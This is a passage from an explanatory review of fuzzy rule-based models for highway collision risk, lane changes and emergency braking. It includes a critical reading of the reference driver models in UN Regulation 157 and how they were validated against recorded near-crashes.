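Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, measured what this training does to the categories. They trained five-rule models on nine datasets, on subjects such as concrete strength and power plant output, and calculated how far apart neighbouring fuzzy sets ended up. Researchers usually want a separation of at least 0.4 on this measure. Ordinary ANFIS was the most accurate method on most datasets, but its separation was only 0.08 to 0.16. If headway ran from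 0 to 3.5 seconds, a separation of 0.11 between curves of equal width would put the centres of "low" and "medium" less than 0.4 seconds apart, and people would struggle to say what the two words meant.

Khaled and colleagues then added a third training step that pushes neighbouring curves apart. It raised the separation to 0.50 on all nine datasets, usually with little loss of accuracy. The share of variation that the model explained fell from 94% to 92% on the power plant data, but from 56% to 43% on data about aircraft wing noise.

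*HyperANFIS* (Pei, Su and colleagues, 2026) changes the geometry of ANFIS to try to make it more accurate. It was about 98.5% accurate on a breast cancer dataset, compared with 91.5% for ordinary ANFIS. But its rules no longer have a separate condition for each input. Instead, each rule applies more strongly the closer a case lies to a typical example in a curved space. Engineers can translate the typical example back into ordinary measurements, but not the rule's boundary, so a condition such as "if headway is low" has no exact counterpart.

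It is hard to tell how far training moved the categories in the lane-change model. Zu and colleagues give the same ranges for the grades before and after training, which suggests the words kept roughly their original meaning. But they don't list the trained curve parameters or the 27 coefficients, so an outsider can check which rules apply in a given scene but can't calculate the final risk.

The evidence on training accuracy is also incomplete. In the US National Library of Medicine's copy of the article, which may differ from the publisher's, the table of training results contains blank placeholders and an instruction to replace them. The conclusion gives an average error of 0.018 on the 0-to-1 risk scale, but the article doesn't explain where the training examples came from or how their reference risk scores were chosen. Without that, a small error shows only that the model closely reproduces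 the reference scores, which could be wrong.

### Four vehicles and a veto

During a lane change, the model calculates a risk for each of four vehicles and takes a weighted average. The car that will be in front in the new lane has a weight of 0.40, and the car that will be behind has 0.30. The follower in the old lane has 0.20, because it matters if the car changing lanes has to return, and the leader in the old lane has 0.10. Zu and colleagues describe these weights as starting values that still need a sensitivity analysis.

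Before the midpoint between the two lanes, the car abandons the lane change if the weighted risk exceeds 0.65. After the midpoint, it normally completes the change and brakes if necessary, because swerving back could be more dangerous. An abandoned lane change can resume only once the risk falls below a second, lower threshold, which keeps the car from wavering.

A weighted average can hide one severe threat among several mild ones. Suppose a car approaching fast from behind in the new lane has a risk of 0.95, while the other three vehicles each have a risk of 0.10. The weighted risk is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.36, far below the threshold. Even if the approaching car's risk were 1, the other three risks would have to average more than 0.5 before the car changing lanes turned back.

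The designers noticed this and added a veto, so that if the risk from any single vehicle reaches a critical level, the system treats the situation as an emergency regardless of the average. They don't specify that level, but they mention a "critical threshold" of about 0.93 when describing one simulated scene. If that is the critical level, a risk of 0.90 from the approaching car would not trigger the veto.

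A further table of decision rules covers that case by calling off the lane change whenever the risk from the new leader or the new follower is high. This table also has gaps. Before the midpoint, it has no row for a low risk from the new leader together with a medium risk from the new follower. Zu and colleagues call these the principal rules, so their program may contain others, which a safety assessor would want to see.

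### The simulated lane changes

Zu and colleagues tested the system in a simulation of a straight three-lane highway, with a detailed model of an Audi A8 and its radars and camera. In one scene the system rejected a lane change, in another the car started one and turned back, and a third had dense traffic. They then ran 1,000 randomised simulations, varying vehicle speeds, sensor noise, road grip and the timing of a cut-in. They compared the trained model with a fuzzy model whose curves they had not trained, and with three simple cut-offs.

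| System | Warning lead time | Smallest clearance | Highest braking demand | Collisions in 1,000 runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained fuzzy model | 1.84 s | 4.82 m | 2.34 m/s² | 0 | 1.2% |
| Untrained fuzzy model | 1.28 s | 3.15 m | 3.68 m/s² | 8 | 5.8% |
| TTC of 2 s or less | 0.86 s | 2.08 m | 4.92 m/s² | 29 | 8.4% |
| Braking demand of 3.5 m/s² or more | 0.98 s | 2.45 m | 4.21 m/s² | 17 | 6.5% |
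| Headway of 1.2 s or less | 0.92 s | 2.20 m | 4.55 m/s² | 24 | 7.9% |

The trained model did best on every measure in the table. It warned almost a second earlier than the TTC cut-off, left more than twice the clearance and raised fewer false alarms. That combination is the most persuasive part of the results, since any system can warn earlier by warning too often.

However, the size of the advantage depends on the cut-offs. While the closing speed stays constant, TTC falls by one second every second. Raising the TTC cut-off from 2 to 3 seconds would therefore give about one extra second of warning, as much as the trained model gained, but it would probably also cause more false alarms. A stricter comparison would try several cut-offs for each system and compare lead times at the same false-alarm rate.

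Some of the benefit may not come from fuzzy sets. The TTC system switched between decisions four times and the trained model never did, but only the trained model's description includes separate thresholds for stopping and resuming, which engineers could add to a TTC rule in a few lines of code. Zu and colleagues attribute the TTC system's collisions to late cut-ins on slippery roads and fault it for ignoring the road's grip. But neither input of their own model measures grip, so its advantage in those cases must come from reacting earlier or from another part of the system.

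The trained fuzzy model clearly outperformed the untrained one, but training may not be the only difference between them, because the untrained model is described as having three inputs and the trained model has two.

The conclusion contrasts the model's transparency with "black-box" reinforcement learning, but the tests didn't compare the model with any deep network, so they don't show which would drive more safely.

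### What no collisions in 1,000 runs can show

A system can complete 1,000 runs without a collision and still have a collision rate above zero. If the true rate were 0.3% per run, the chance of 1,000 collision-free runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit on the collision rate is therefore about 0.3%, or one collision in 333 runs. For an upper limit of one in a million, researchers would need about three million collision-free runs.

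This limit applies only to runs generated in the same way. The simulated car travelled at 90 to 120 km/h, and the cut-in came after 1 to 3.5 seconds. Most ordinary lane changes are easier than that, so the real collision rate might be much lower. But real traffic also includes things the simulation left out, and the runs give no information about those.

The runs are more informative as a comparison. The untrained fuzzy model had eight collisions and the trained one had none. If the two were equally safe, each collision would have been equally likely with either model, and the chance of all eight happening with the untrained one would be 1 in 256.

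Other researchers have tested rule-based models on data from real roads. For *A recognition model of driving risk based on Belief Rule-Base methodology*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) recorded 30 taxi drivers on a Chinese expressway. Experts watched the videos and rated the risk at 500 moments as none, medium or large. After training on 300 of these moments, the model agreed with the experts on about 90% of the rest. In *Research on a Lane-Changing Model With Advance Decision-Making Function*, Liu and Jin (2026) combined fuzzy rules with a neural network and reached 90% decision accuracy on recorded traffic.

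Tests on recordings avoid the artificial traffic of a simulation, but recorded vehicles can't respond to the model's decisions, so nobody learns whether those decisions would have prevented a crash. Sun and colleagues' recordings contained no collisions. Zu and colleagues accept that their system still needs tests with real hardware and vehicles.

### An error in the braking formula

The lane-change model calculates braking demand with a formula from school physics. In the cut-in scene, where a car travelling at 25 m/s has another car 20 m ahead at 20 m/s, it gives:

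(25² − 20²) ÷ (2 × 20) = 5.6 m/s²

This is the braking needed to slow the car from 25 to 20 m/s within 20 m of road, but the car has much more road than that because the car ahead keeps moving. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) traces the usual measure of braking demand to Cooper and Ferguson in 1976. This measure assumes that the car ahead maintains its speed. *Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) gives the formula as the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, which yields only about 0.6 m/s² for the cut-in.

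The lower figure is easy to check. Braking at 0.625 m/s², the car takes 8 seconds to slow to 20 m/s and covers 180 m. The car ahead covers 160 m in that time, so the 20 m gap closes just as the speeds become equal. At 5.6 m/s², the speeds match after 0.9 seconds, with almost 18 m of the gap left.

The model's formula is correct when the vehicle ahead is stationary. Otherwise it overstates the demand by a factor equal to the sum of the two speeds divided by their difference, which is 9 in this scene. If the car ahead were moving at 24 m/s instead of 20, the factor would be 49. The error is therefore worst in ordinary highway traffic, where speeds are similar.

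In the cut-in scene, the error changes which rules apply. The mistaken demand of 5.6 m/s² (0.57 g) is high, so with a headway of 0.8 seconds the starting grades are "very high" and "high". The correct demand of 0.06 g is low, so the grades would be "high" and "medium". The cut-in would still rate as risky because of the short headway, but one grade lower.

The formula doesn't work well as a safety margin against the car ahead braking. If that car braked to a stop at 8 m/s², the car behind would have to brake at about 6.9 m/s² even if it reacted instantly. The figure of 5.6 m/s² is therefore too low when the car ahead brakes hard, although it is too high when that car keeps its speed.

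The formula can also rank dangers in the wrong order. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary car 20 m ahead. It will hit that car in 1.3 seconds unless it brakes at 5.6 m/s², and the formula gets this case right. But the formula gives the gentle cut-in the same braking demand, and the cut-in has a shorter headway (0.8 seconds instead of 1.3), so the model must rate it as at least as dangerous as the stationary car.

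Training can't have corrected this, because the trained risk is monotonic over the whole range of inputs. Zu and colleagues checked this numerically to show that the model behaves sensibly. Monotonicity would be a useful guarantee if the inputs were correct, but with this formula it guarantees that the model ranks risks in the wrong order.

The same paper uses the correct formula elsewhere, to measure the braking demand each system faced in the simulations. The two formulas are many pages apart, but anyone with a calculator can find the conflict by applying both to the same scene, without access to the code or the training data.

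Readability made the error easy to find, but the error was still published. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar error. It defines the usual measure correctly in words but leaves the factor of two out of the formula, which would give 1.25 m/s² for the cut-in.

The error also makes the simulation results harder to interpret. A system that overstates braking demand will tend to warn earlier and keep more distance, however good or bad its rules are, so some of the extra warning time could come from the mistake. Zu and colleagues could find out by correcting the formula, retraining the model and repeating the simulations.

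The letters for the surrounding vehicles also change meaning partway through the paper. In the definition of the weights, D is the new leader, with a weight of 0.40. In the table of starting positions, which has only three surrounding vehicles, D is the follower in the old lane. If the program kept each weight with its letter, it gave the largest weight to the wrong vehicle. The paper doesn't include enough detail to tell whether this happened, so checking would require the code.

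### Rules from near-crashes

Zu and colleagues started with rules and adjusted them, whereas Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2019) started with driver behavior in *A forward collision avoidance algorithm based on driver braking behavior*. They wanted to know when a car should brake automatically, and reasoned that how people brake in an emergency shows how dangerous the situation was.

Their data came from the "100-car" study, in which Virginia Tech recorded everyday driving, including 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. The researchers kept only near-crashes in which a driver avoided hitting the car in front by braking alone, and excluded those in which a vehicle changed lanes or cut in. After they removed recordings with missing data or no clear start to the emergency braking, 97 braking curves from 43 drivers remained.

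A computer then sorted the curves into two groups by similarity. It compared how quickly the braking built up and how hard the drivers braked. For the second comparison, it stretched the curves in time so that short and long episodes could be matched. The researchers labelled the 35 curves in one group high risk (average peak 8.7 m/s²) and the 62 in the other medium risk (average peak 6.8 m/s²). This labelling assumes that harder braking means greater danger, although a nervous driver may brake harder than necessary. The researchers did not separate the effects of different drivers because they had too few cases.

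The rules use TTC, headway and a third quantity, the final distance. This is the gap that would remain if the car ahead braked as hard as possible and the driver behind did the same after a reaction time. A negative value means a collision. Each quantity is either "critical" or "soft", with a gradual change between the two:

| Quantity | Fully critical | Fully soft |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | Below 0.56 s | Above 3.03 s |
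| Headway | Below 0.76 s | Above 3.75 s |
| Final distance | Below −14.5 m | Above −8.0 m |

The eight rules, one for each combination, reduce to counting the critical quantities. The risk is low if there are none, medium if there is one, and high if there are two or more. When the risk is high, the car brakes automatically. An engineer can remember the whole procedure, which is true of few emergency-braking models.

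The cut-offs are less intuitive than the rules. An optimisation program set them to reproduce the high and medium labels as well as possible, and it scored 0.876 out of 1 on the same cases used for tuning. Under these cut-offs, a headway of 2 seconds is critical to degree 0.66, although it would satisfy the common legal rule of 1.8 seconds. The researchers allowed the change from critical to soft headway to span at most 3 seconds, and the program set it to 2.997, so a higher limit might have produced an even wider range.

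### Avoided crashes and needless braking

Xiong and colleagues tested the rules in simulations of the emergency-braking tests used by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. In these tests a car approaches another that is stationary, moving more slowly or braking. They compared their rules with four braking algorithms published between 1994 and 2008.

Only the fuzzy rules and an algorithm from Mazda avoided a collision in every test. The other three hit the car ahead in several tests where it was stationary or braking, and when they avoided it, they sometimes stopped less than 2 m away. The Mazda algorithm tended to brake too early, and could leave a gap of over 20 m when the car ahead was moving slowly and the test car was travelling at more than 80 km/h. The fuzzy rules generally left between 2 and 12 m, which the researchers consider a better balance between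 avoiding crashes and interfering with the driver.

The final gap measures interference only indirectly, however, because every test contained a real hazard. The simulations could show whether the car braked too early but not whether it braked for no reason. Counting needless braking would require long periods of normal driving, and the researchers suggest further tests with human drivers. They also found that the rules left unexpectedly large gaps when the car approached a slower one at more than 70 km/h, probably because few of the near-crashes happened at such speeds.

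The cut-in scene lies outside the data on both counts, since the car is travelling at 90 km/h and the researchers excluded cut-ins. It is still useful for seeing how the rules behave. The TTC of 4 seconds is soft and the headway of 0.8 seconds is critical, so everything depends on the final distance. With maximum braking of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 second, values that the researchers use for illustration, it is:

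20 + (20² − 25²) ÷ (2 × 8) − 25 × 1 = −19 m

That final distance is critical, so the risk is high and the car makes an emergency stop. But an automatic system doesn't need a full second to react. If the reaction time were less than about 0.7 seconds, the final distance would be more soft than critical, the risk would be medium, and the car would not brake. The cut-offs depend on the reaction time, so anyone who shortened it would have to fit them again.

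The same settings would also cause emergency braking when nothing has happened. If a car follows 13 m behind another and both hold a steady 90 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite. But the headway is 0.52 seconds and the final distance is −12 m, and both count as more critical than soft. Under the rules, the risk is therefore high. Following this closely is dangerous, but the driver could restore a safe gap by easing off the accelerator, whereas sudden hard braking could surprise the driver behind.

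## The fuzzy driver model in UN Regulation 157

No automated car can avoid every crash, because another driver can always swerve in too late and too close. Before approving such a car, an authority therefore has to decide which crashes it must avoid. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires that automated lane keeping systems not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". These systems steer, accelerate and brake on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation from oncoming traffic. The original version of the regulation, adopted in 2021, limited them to 60 km/h, but the amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h and so covers a cut-in at 90 km/h.

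"Preventable" means preventable by a competent and careful human driver, and Annex 3 of the regulation provides a simulated driver to test this. Testers put the simulated driver into a traffic situation. If it brakes in time, the situation counts as preventable and the automated car has to avoid the crash too. The simulated driver is a standard for approval and never controls a real car. Manufacturers are largely free to design the car's own planner.

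*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compares other options that regulators had. They could set a target for accidents or deaths and ask the manufacturer to prove that the car meets it. But fatal crashes are so rare that, by one estimate the paper cites, 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to prove that they were safer than people. It is far easier to check whether a car copes with a defined set of situations. But passing such a test gives little indication of how many accidents the car will prevent, and badly chosen requirements could make driving worse.

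Annex 3 contains two simulated drivers and says only that "guidance can be taken" from them. It doesn't specify which one takes precedence if their results differ. Both cover three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, and a car ahead brakes suddenly. Both can brake but not steer.

### Two simulated drivers

The older of the two, the competent and careful driver model, uses fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, the simulated driver ignores the other car while that car's centre stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its lane, which counts as normal wandering. Once the car leaves that zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Even then, the driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is under 2 seconds, and does so as in an emergency, reaching 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds.

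The newer one, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes gently before it becomes an emergency. It begins with a sideways check. The other car must be ahead, slower, and moving towards the automated car's path. It must also arrive before the automated car has passed it:

sideways gap ÷ sideways speed < (gap ahead + lengths of both cars) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 s

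If all of this holds, the model computes two metrics for the gap ahead. The proactive metric is the degree to which the gap would be unsafe if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. The critical metric is the degree to which a collision is imminent even if the car ahead keeps its speed. Each is a membership function that equals 0 at a "safe" distance and 1 at an "unsafe" distance.

The regulation fixes these values:

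| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.75 s |
| Comfortable braking | 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking by the automated car | 6 m/s² |
| Hardest braking by the other car | 7 m/s² |
| Gap to leave when both cars have stopped | 2 m |
| Rate at which braking builds up | 12.65 m/s³ |

Let v be the automated car's speed and u the other car's speed. With the regulation's values filled in, the distances for the proactive metric are:

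safe distance = 0.75v + v² ÷ 8 − u² ÷ 14 + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v² ÷ 12 − u² ÷ 14

proactive metric = (safe distance + 2 − gap) ÷ (safe distance − unsafe distance), kept between 0 and 1

The critical metric uses the closing speed c, which is v − u. While the automated car holds a steady speed, its distances are:

safe distance = 0.75c + c² ÷ 8

unsafe distance = 0.75c + c² ÷ 12

critical metric = (safe distance − gap) ÷ (safe distance − unsafe distance), kept between 0 and 1

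Two rules turn the metrics into braking. If the critical metric is 0, the braking is 4 m/s² times the proactive metric. If the critical metric is above 0, the braking is 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical metric, so it can reach 6 m/s².

### Both drivers in the cut-in scene

In the example scene, a car at 20 m/s has just cut in 20 m ahead of a car at 25 m/s. The car cutting in is assumed to be still moving sideways, so the sideways check holds. For the proactive metric, the safe distance is 70.3 m and the unsafe distance is 42.3 m. The 20 m gap is far below both, so the metric is 1. For the critical metric, the distances are only 6.9 m and 5.8 m, so that metric is 0. The fuzzy driver therefore brakes at 4 m/s².

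The threshold driver doesn't brake yet, because the TTC is 4 seconds. It waits until the gap has shrunk to 10 m and then brakes hard.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts braking | After 2 s | After 0.75 s |
| Gap at that moment | 10 m | 16 m |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Smallest gap | About 7 m | About 12 m |

Both simulated drivers avoid the crash, so it is preventable, and an automated car that hit the other car would fall short of the standard. But the two drivers behave very differently. At these speeds the fuzzy driver starts to respond at any gap below 72 m, which corresponds to a time to collision (TTC) of more than 14 seconds.

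This caution would be a nuisance in a real car. Suppose two cars travel in the same lane at a steady 90 km/h, 45 m apart, which is the gap that the common half-the-speed rule requires. The formulas give a proactive metric of 0.40, and the fuzzy driver in the second car brakes at 1.6 m/s², even though the car ahead has not slowed. This matters less when the model is used to judge whether a driver could have avoided a particular crash.

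### Why the regulation adopted the fuzzy model

Mattas and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, designed the Fuzzy Safety Model and compared it with the threshold model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (a set of rules from the company Mobileye), and a shorter formula from the main text of the regulation. That formula requires a car to avoid the collision if TTC exceeds the closing speed divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. For the cut-in scene, that limit is 0.77 seconds.

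The researchers first simulated cut-ins at speeds of up to 130 km/h, varying the gap and how quickly the other car moved sideways. The threshold model and the short formula gave similar results, since both depend on time to collision (TTC) and react only to emergencies. The fuzzy model and Mobileye's rules avoided additional crashes in which the other car started far ahead and moved over slowly. Mobileye's rules avoided slightly more of these because they brake at full strength, while the fuzzy model starts braking gently.

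But Mobileye's rules also caused crashes that none of the other models had. In these cases the other car was close and drifting over slowly, and the automated car was much faster. If the automated car had kept its speed, it would have passed before the other car moved into its path, but braking kept it in the way. The sideways check in the fuzzy model prevents this mistake.

The researchers then used highD, a public dataset of traffic that drones filmed at six places on German highways near Cologne. They picked out cut-ins in which TTC fell to 5 seconds or less. No crashes occur in the dataset, so a good model should class all of these situations as preventable. They also selected pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes, to see whether the models braked for no reason. In three examples they show, the human driver had begun to slow down before the other car reached the lane marking.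 From this they draw their main argument for the fuzzy model, that if careful people anticipate a cut-in, an automated car should have to as well.

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* concludes that the fuzzy model was the most suitable of the four. According to the paper's abstract, these results led to the model's inclusion in the proposal to amend the regulation, which aimed to set a higher safety standard for the first automated cars on the market.

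The evidence was weaker than that suggests. Crash-free traffic can show that a model is too lenient, if the model crashes where people didn't, but not where the limits of human ability lie. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they therefore didn't calibrate the parameters. They also used 3 m/s² for comfortable braking, whereas the regulation uses 4 m/s². In the cut-in scene, the fuzzy driver starts to respond at a gap of 98 m with their value and 72 m with the regulation's, so the model they tested was more cautious than the one in the regulation.

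Mattas and colleagues also describe the threshold model differently from the regulation. In the regulation, the simulated driver perceives the risk 0.4 seconds after the other car leaves its wandering zone. In their description, the driver perceives it once the car is 0.72 m beyond the zone. The two agree only if the car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s, the fastest sideways speed in the simulations. At 0.3 m/s, covering 0.72 m takes 2.4 seconds. If their program follows their description, the threshold model could react up to 2 seconds too late in slow cut-ins, where the fuzzy model had its biggest advantage.

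### Thirty-eight near-crashes

A stricter test uses situations in which people only just avoided a crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) ran such a test in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, and found no earlier one. They used data from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers, to reconstruct 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver braked. They did this mostly by marking the other car's position by hand in the video.

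They then removed the human reaction. From the moment the real driver began to brake, the simulated car kept its speed, and the other car followed its recorded path. Without a reaction, 24 of the 38 situations ended in a crash. Finally, they let each of the regulation's two driver models take over the car and brake when its rules required it.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
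| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The threshold model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked at all, typically by half a second. In all three of its crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model reacted too late because its delay is always 1.15 seconds, however fast the other car approaches, and begins only once that car has left its wandering zone. A driver who sees a car darting across would react sooner. These crashes are a serious flaw in a model used to judge automated cars, because the regulation could excuse an automated car for a crash that an ordinary driver avoided.

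The fuzzy model typically braked 0.7 seconds before the human and never crashed. A crash was possible in only 24 situations, so this is weak evidence of a low crash rate. The true rate could be as high as 12%, by the same calculation as for the 1,000 simulated lane changes.

The recordings partly support the case for anticipation. In 63% of the events, the human driver began to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The fuzzy model did so in 71% of the events and the threshold model in 35%, so the fuzzy model is much closer to human drivers on this measure.

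However, the fuzzy model sometimes braked when there was little reason to. In five events it reacted more than 2 seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect the model is too sensitive to small sideways movements. They point out that Mattas and colleagues had also found that it often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking in the German data.

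The formula for the sideways check explains this. Suppose the other car in the cut-in scene is still in its own lane, 1.6 m to the side, and both cars are 4.5 m long. The time limit for the other car to arrive is then (20 + 9) ÷ 5 + 0.1 = 5.9 seconds. A drift of 0.3 m/s would bring it over in 5.3 seconds, so the fuzzy driver would brake at 4 m/s². If the other car were only 1 m/s slower than the automated car, the limit would rise to about 29 seconds. A drift of 6 cm per second would then be enough, and people rarely hold a lane that precisely. The check is therefore most sensitive when cars travel at nearly the same speed, which is the most ordinary kind of traffic.

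When the fuzzy driver is used as a benchmark, its false alarms can distort the judgement of which crashes are preventable. Olleja and colleagues describe a driver who drifts slightly within the lane and then, a second or two later, suddenly cuts in. The fuzzy driver has already braked because of the drift and avoids the crash. A competent human would have ignored the drift and might have crashed. The regulation would then class the crash as preventable and hold the automated car to a higher standard than a careful person can meet. Some people might welcome a higher standard, but the regulation describes this one as human performance.

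### How careful the human drivers were

The comparison depends on who the human drivers were, as Olleja and colleagues discuss in the 2024 preprint of their study. In their sample, 66% of drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed US drivers, and young drivers tend to notice hazards later.

SHRP2's software found near-crashes mostly by looking for sudden manoeuvres such as hard braking, so it probably missed the most careful drivers, who saw the cut-in coming and eased off early. It also missed drivers who never noticed the danger and were lucky. This has the opposite effect on the sample, but the researchers think it is less common. They also left out events in which distraction played a part and those in which the driver swerved instead of braking. On balance, they believe their sample represents average drivers or slightly worse ones.

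This makes the threshold model look even worse, since it was slower than drivers who were probably not especially careful. It also makes the fuzzy model look better, because a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than this sample did, so the typical lead of 0.7 seconds might be about right. The main evidence against the fuzzy model is the handful of very early reactions and the false alarms in the German data, which would still be problems if the model were compared with more careful drivers.

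The results also may not hold in Europe, where the regulation applies, because all 38 events happened in the United States, where roads and crash rates are different. The researchers looked only at the car that cut in, so some drivers may have braked for another reason. They tested only cut-ins, not the other two situations in the regulation.

### A measure of urgency

Olleja and colleagues propose adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the other car's sideways speed or the time until it enters the automated car's path. The threshold driver would then react faster to a car that moves across quickly, and the fuzzy driver would ignore one that would take many seconds to enter that path.

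Suppose the fuzzy model's sideways check also required the other car to arrive within 3 seconds. In the example above, a drift of 0.3 m/s from 1.6 m away would no longer cause braking, but a real cut-in at 0.8 m/s would still cause it, because that car would arrive in 2 seconds. However, some drivers change lanes slowly, and the model would brake later for them than it does now. The early braking that Mattas and colleagues valued was most useful in those cases. Choosing the limit would therefore require data on how people respond to slow lane changes.

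The preprint mentions two more ambitious remedies. One would base the reaction on the margins at which drivers begin to feel uncomfortable, which experiments can measure. The other is a model from the self-driving company Waymo, in which the simulated driver reacts when traffic departs from its predictions. Unlike the models in the regulation, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, a doctoral thesis by Olleja (2026), defines the start of a lane change by sideways speed as well as position. The thesis also notes that experts are still debating whether regulations should contain such models.

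### Grading difficulty and adding steering

The Joint Research Centre has found further uses for the fuzzy model. Because its metrics run from 0 to 1, it can grade how hard a crash is to avoid, whereas a yes-or-no model can only class it as preventable or not. This helps testers choose difficult cases for the limited number of tests they can run on a track. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) staged cut-ins in front of automated cars and concluded that such tests are feasible and that the model sorts preventable cut-ins effectively by difficulty. That supports using the model to plan tests, but it doesn't answer the criticism about sideways drift, which concerns whether the model brakes when a person would.

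*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, a 2025 study on open roads, uses the model to judge cars that change lanes with driver assistance, based on the difficulty they create for the car behind. The researchers also measured how hard the driver behind actually braked. They warn that this braking may differ from the model's rating, because drivers temporarily accept smaller gaps after a lane change.

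Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) let one of the regulation's models change lanes to avoid a crash. This produced a more demanding standard, especially when the difference in speed was large, probably because the distance needed to brake grows with the square of the closing speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it. But swerving also requires a free lane and the presence of mind to use it, so someone would have to check how often competent drivers manage this.

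### What publication made possible

The United Nations text contains the fuzzy model's formulas and parameters and links to an open program that runs it. Anyone can therefore repeat the calculations, and several groups outside the Joint Research Centre have done so. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) used the four models from Mattas and colleagues to represent automated cars and examined how the choice of test parameters affects different systems. Solin's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology compared two reference driver models with the share of cut-in crashes that braking alone could theoretically avoid.

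Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, added a rival model to the Joint Research Centre's simulator. Their model calculates the probability of a lane change from the other car's sideways position and speed. They ran all five models through the simulated cut-ins and counted the crashes:

| Model | Crashes at 10–60 km/h | Crashes at 70–130 km/h |
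|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Short formula in the regulation | 14.1% | 20.4% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Mobileye's rules | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Talluri and colleagues' model | 6.8% | 9.2% |

These percentages depend on the mix of simulated situations, many of them extreme, and don't predict crash rates on the road. The 0.72 m discrepancy may also affect the threshold model's figure, which comes from the same simulator. A lower percentage doesn't make a model a better standard, either. If the simulated driver never crashed, every crash would count as preventable, which no standard based on human driving could justify. Talluri and colleagues have shown that their model avoids more high-speed crashes than the fuzzy one, but not that it behaves more like a careful person.

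Other outsiders found oddities in the formulas. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which uses the fuzzy model to test automated cars, notes that the 2 m standstill gap enters the proactive metric twice. It also notes that the critical metric is not always gradual. If the automated car is already braking enough to become slower than the other car within the reaction time, the safe and unsafe distances are equal, so the metric can only be 0 or 1.

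The regulation's formula for that same case differs from the one in Mattas and colleagues' paper by a minus sign, and gives a negative distance. No real gap can be smaller than that, so the critical metric would stay at 0 however close the cars were. The practical effect is small because the case matters only at gaps below about 1.1 m, but a programmer who copied the regulation exactly would get a slightly different driver model from one who copied the paper.

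A hand calculation also shows a sudden jump in braking, though the model is meant to brake gradually. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car. At a gap of 97 m, the critical metric is 0 and the fuzzy driver's rules give braking of about 0.6 m/s². At 96.8 m, the critical metric is just above 0 and the rules give 4 m/s². The limit on how fast braking can build up softens the jump, but the rules still contain the kind of sharp threshold that fuzzy sets are supposed to remove.

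Some of this criticism didn't depend on readable rules. Olleja and colleagues could have tested a published neural network on the same 38 near-crashes to see whether it braked too early or too late. But readable rules helped them trace the threshold model's crashes to a fixed delay and the fuzzy model's false alarms to a check that doesn't account for urgency, and suggest a specific change to each model.

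Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives neither sources nor reasons for the threshold model's parameters, although Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some background. A reader of the regulation can see that the simulated driver waits until TTC falls below 2 seconds, but not why a competent and careful person would wait that long.

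## Rules compared with learned planners

Readable rules would be a poor choice for a car if they made it drive much worse. To check whether they do, researchers have compared readable models and trained networks on the same tasks in highway simulations, scenes from recorded city traffic, and tests with rendered camera images. Which one performs better varies from test to test.

### Copying a network with if-then rules

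In *Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization*, Soares, Angelov and colleagues (2021) looked for rules that made the same choices as an existing network. Ford supplied the network, which had learned to drive on a simulated highway by reinforcement learning. It received 20 numbers, mostly the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, and chose one of eight actions, such as maintaining speed, braking hard or changing to the left lane.

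The researchers recorded 256,960 of the network's decisions and sorted them by action. For each action, an algorithm then went through the recorded moments one by one and picked out prototypes. A moment became a new prototype if it was more typical or more unusual than all the existing ones, or if it was too far from the nearest one. Otherwise it joined the nearest prototype's group. This produced one long rule per action, such as "if the situation resembles prototype 1, or prototype 2, or prototype 3, then brake hard." In a new situation, the model chooses the action whose rule contains the best-matching prototype. The model is fuzzy because resemblance comes in degrees, but it defines its categories with examples instead of words such as "short".

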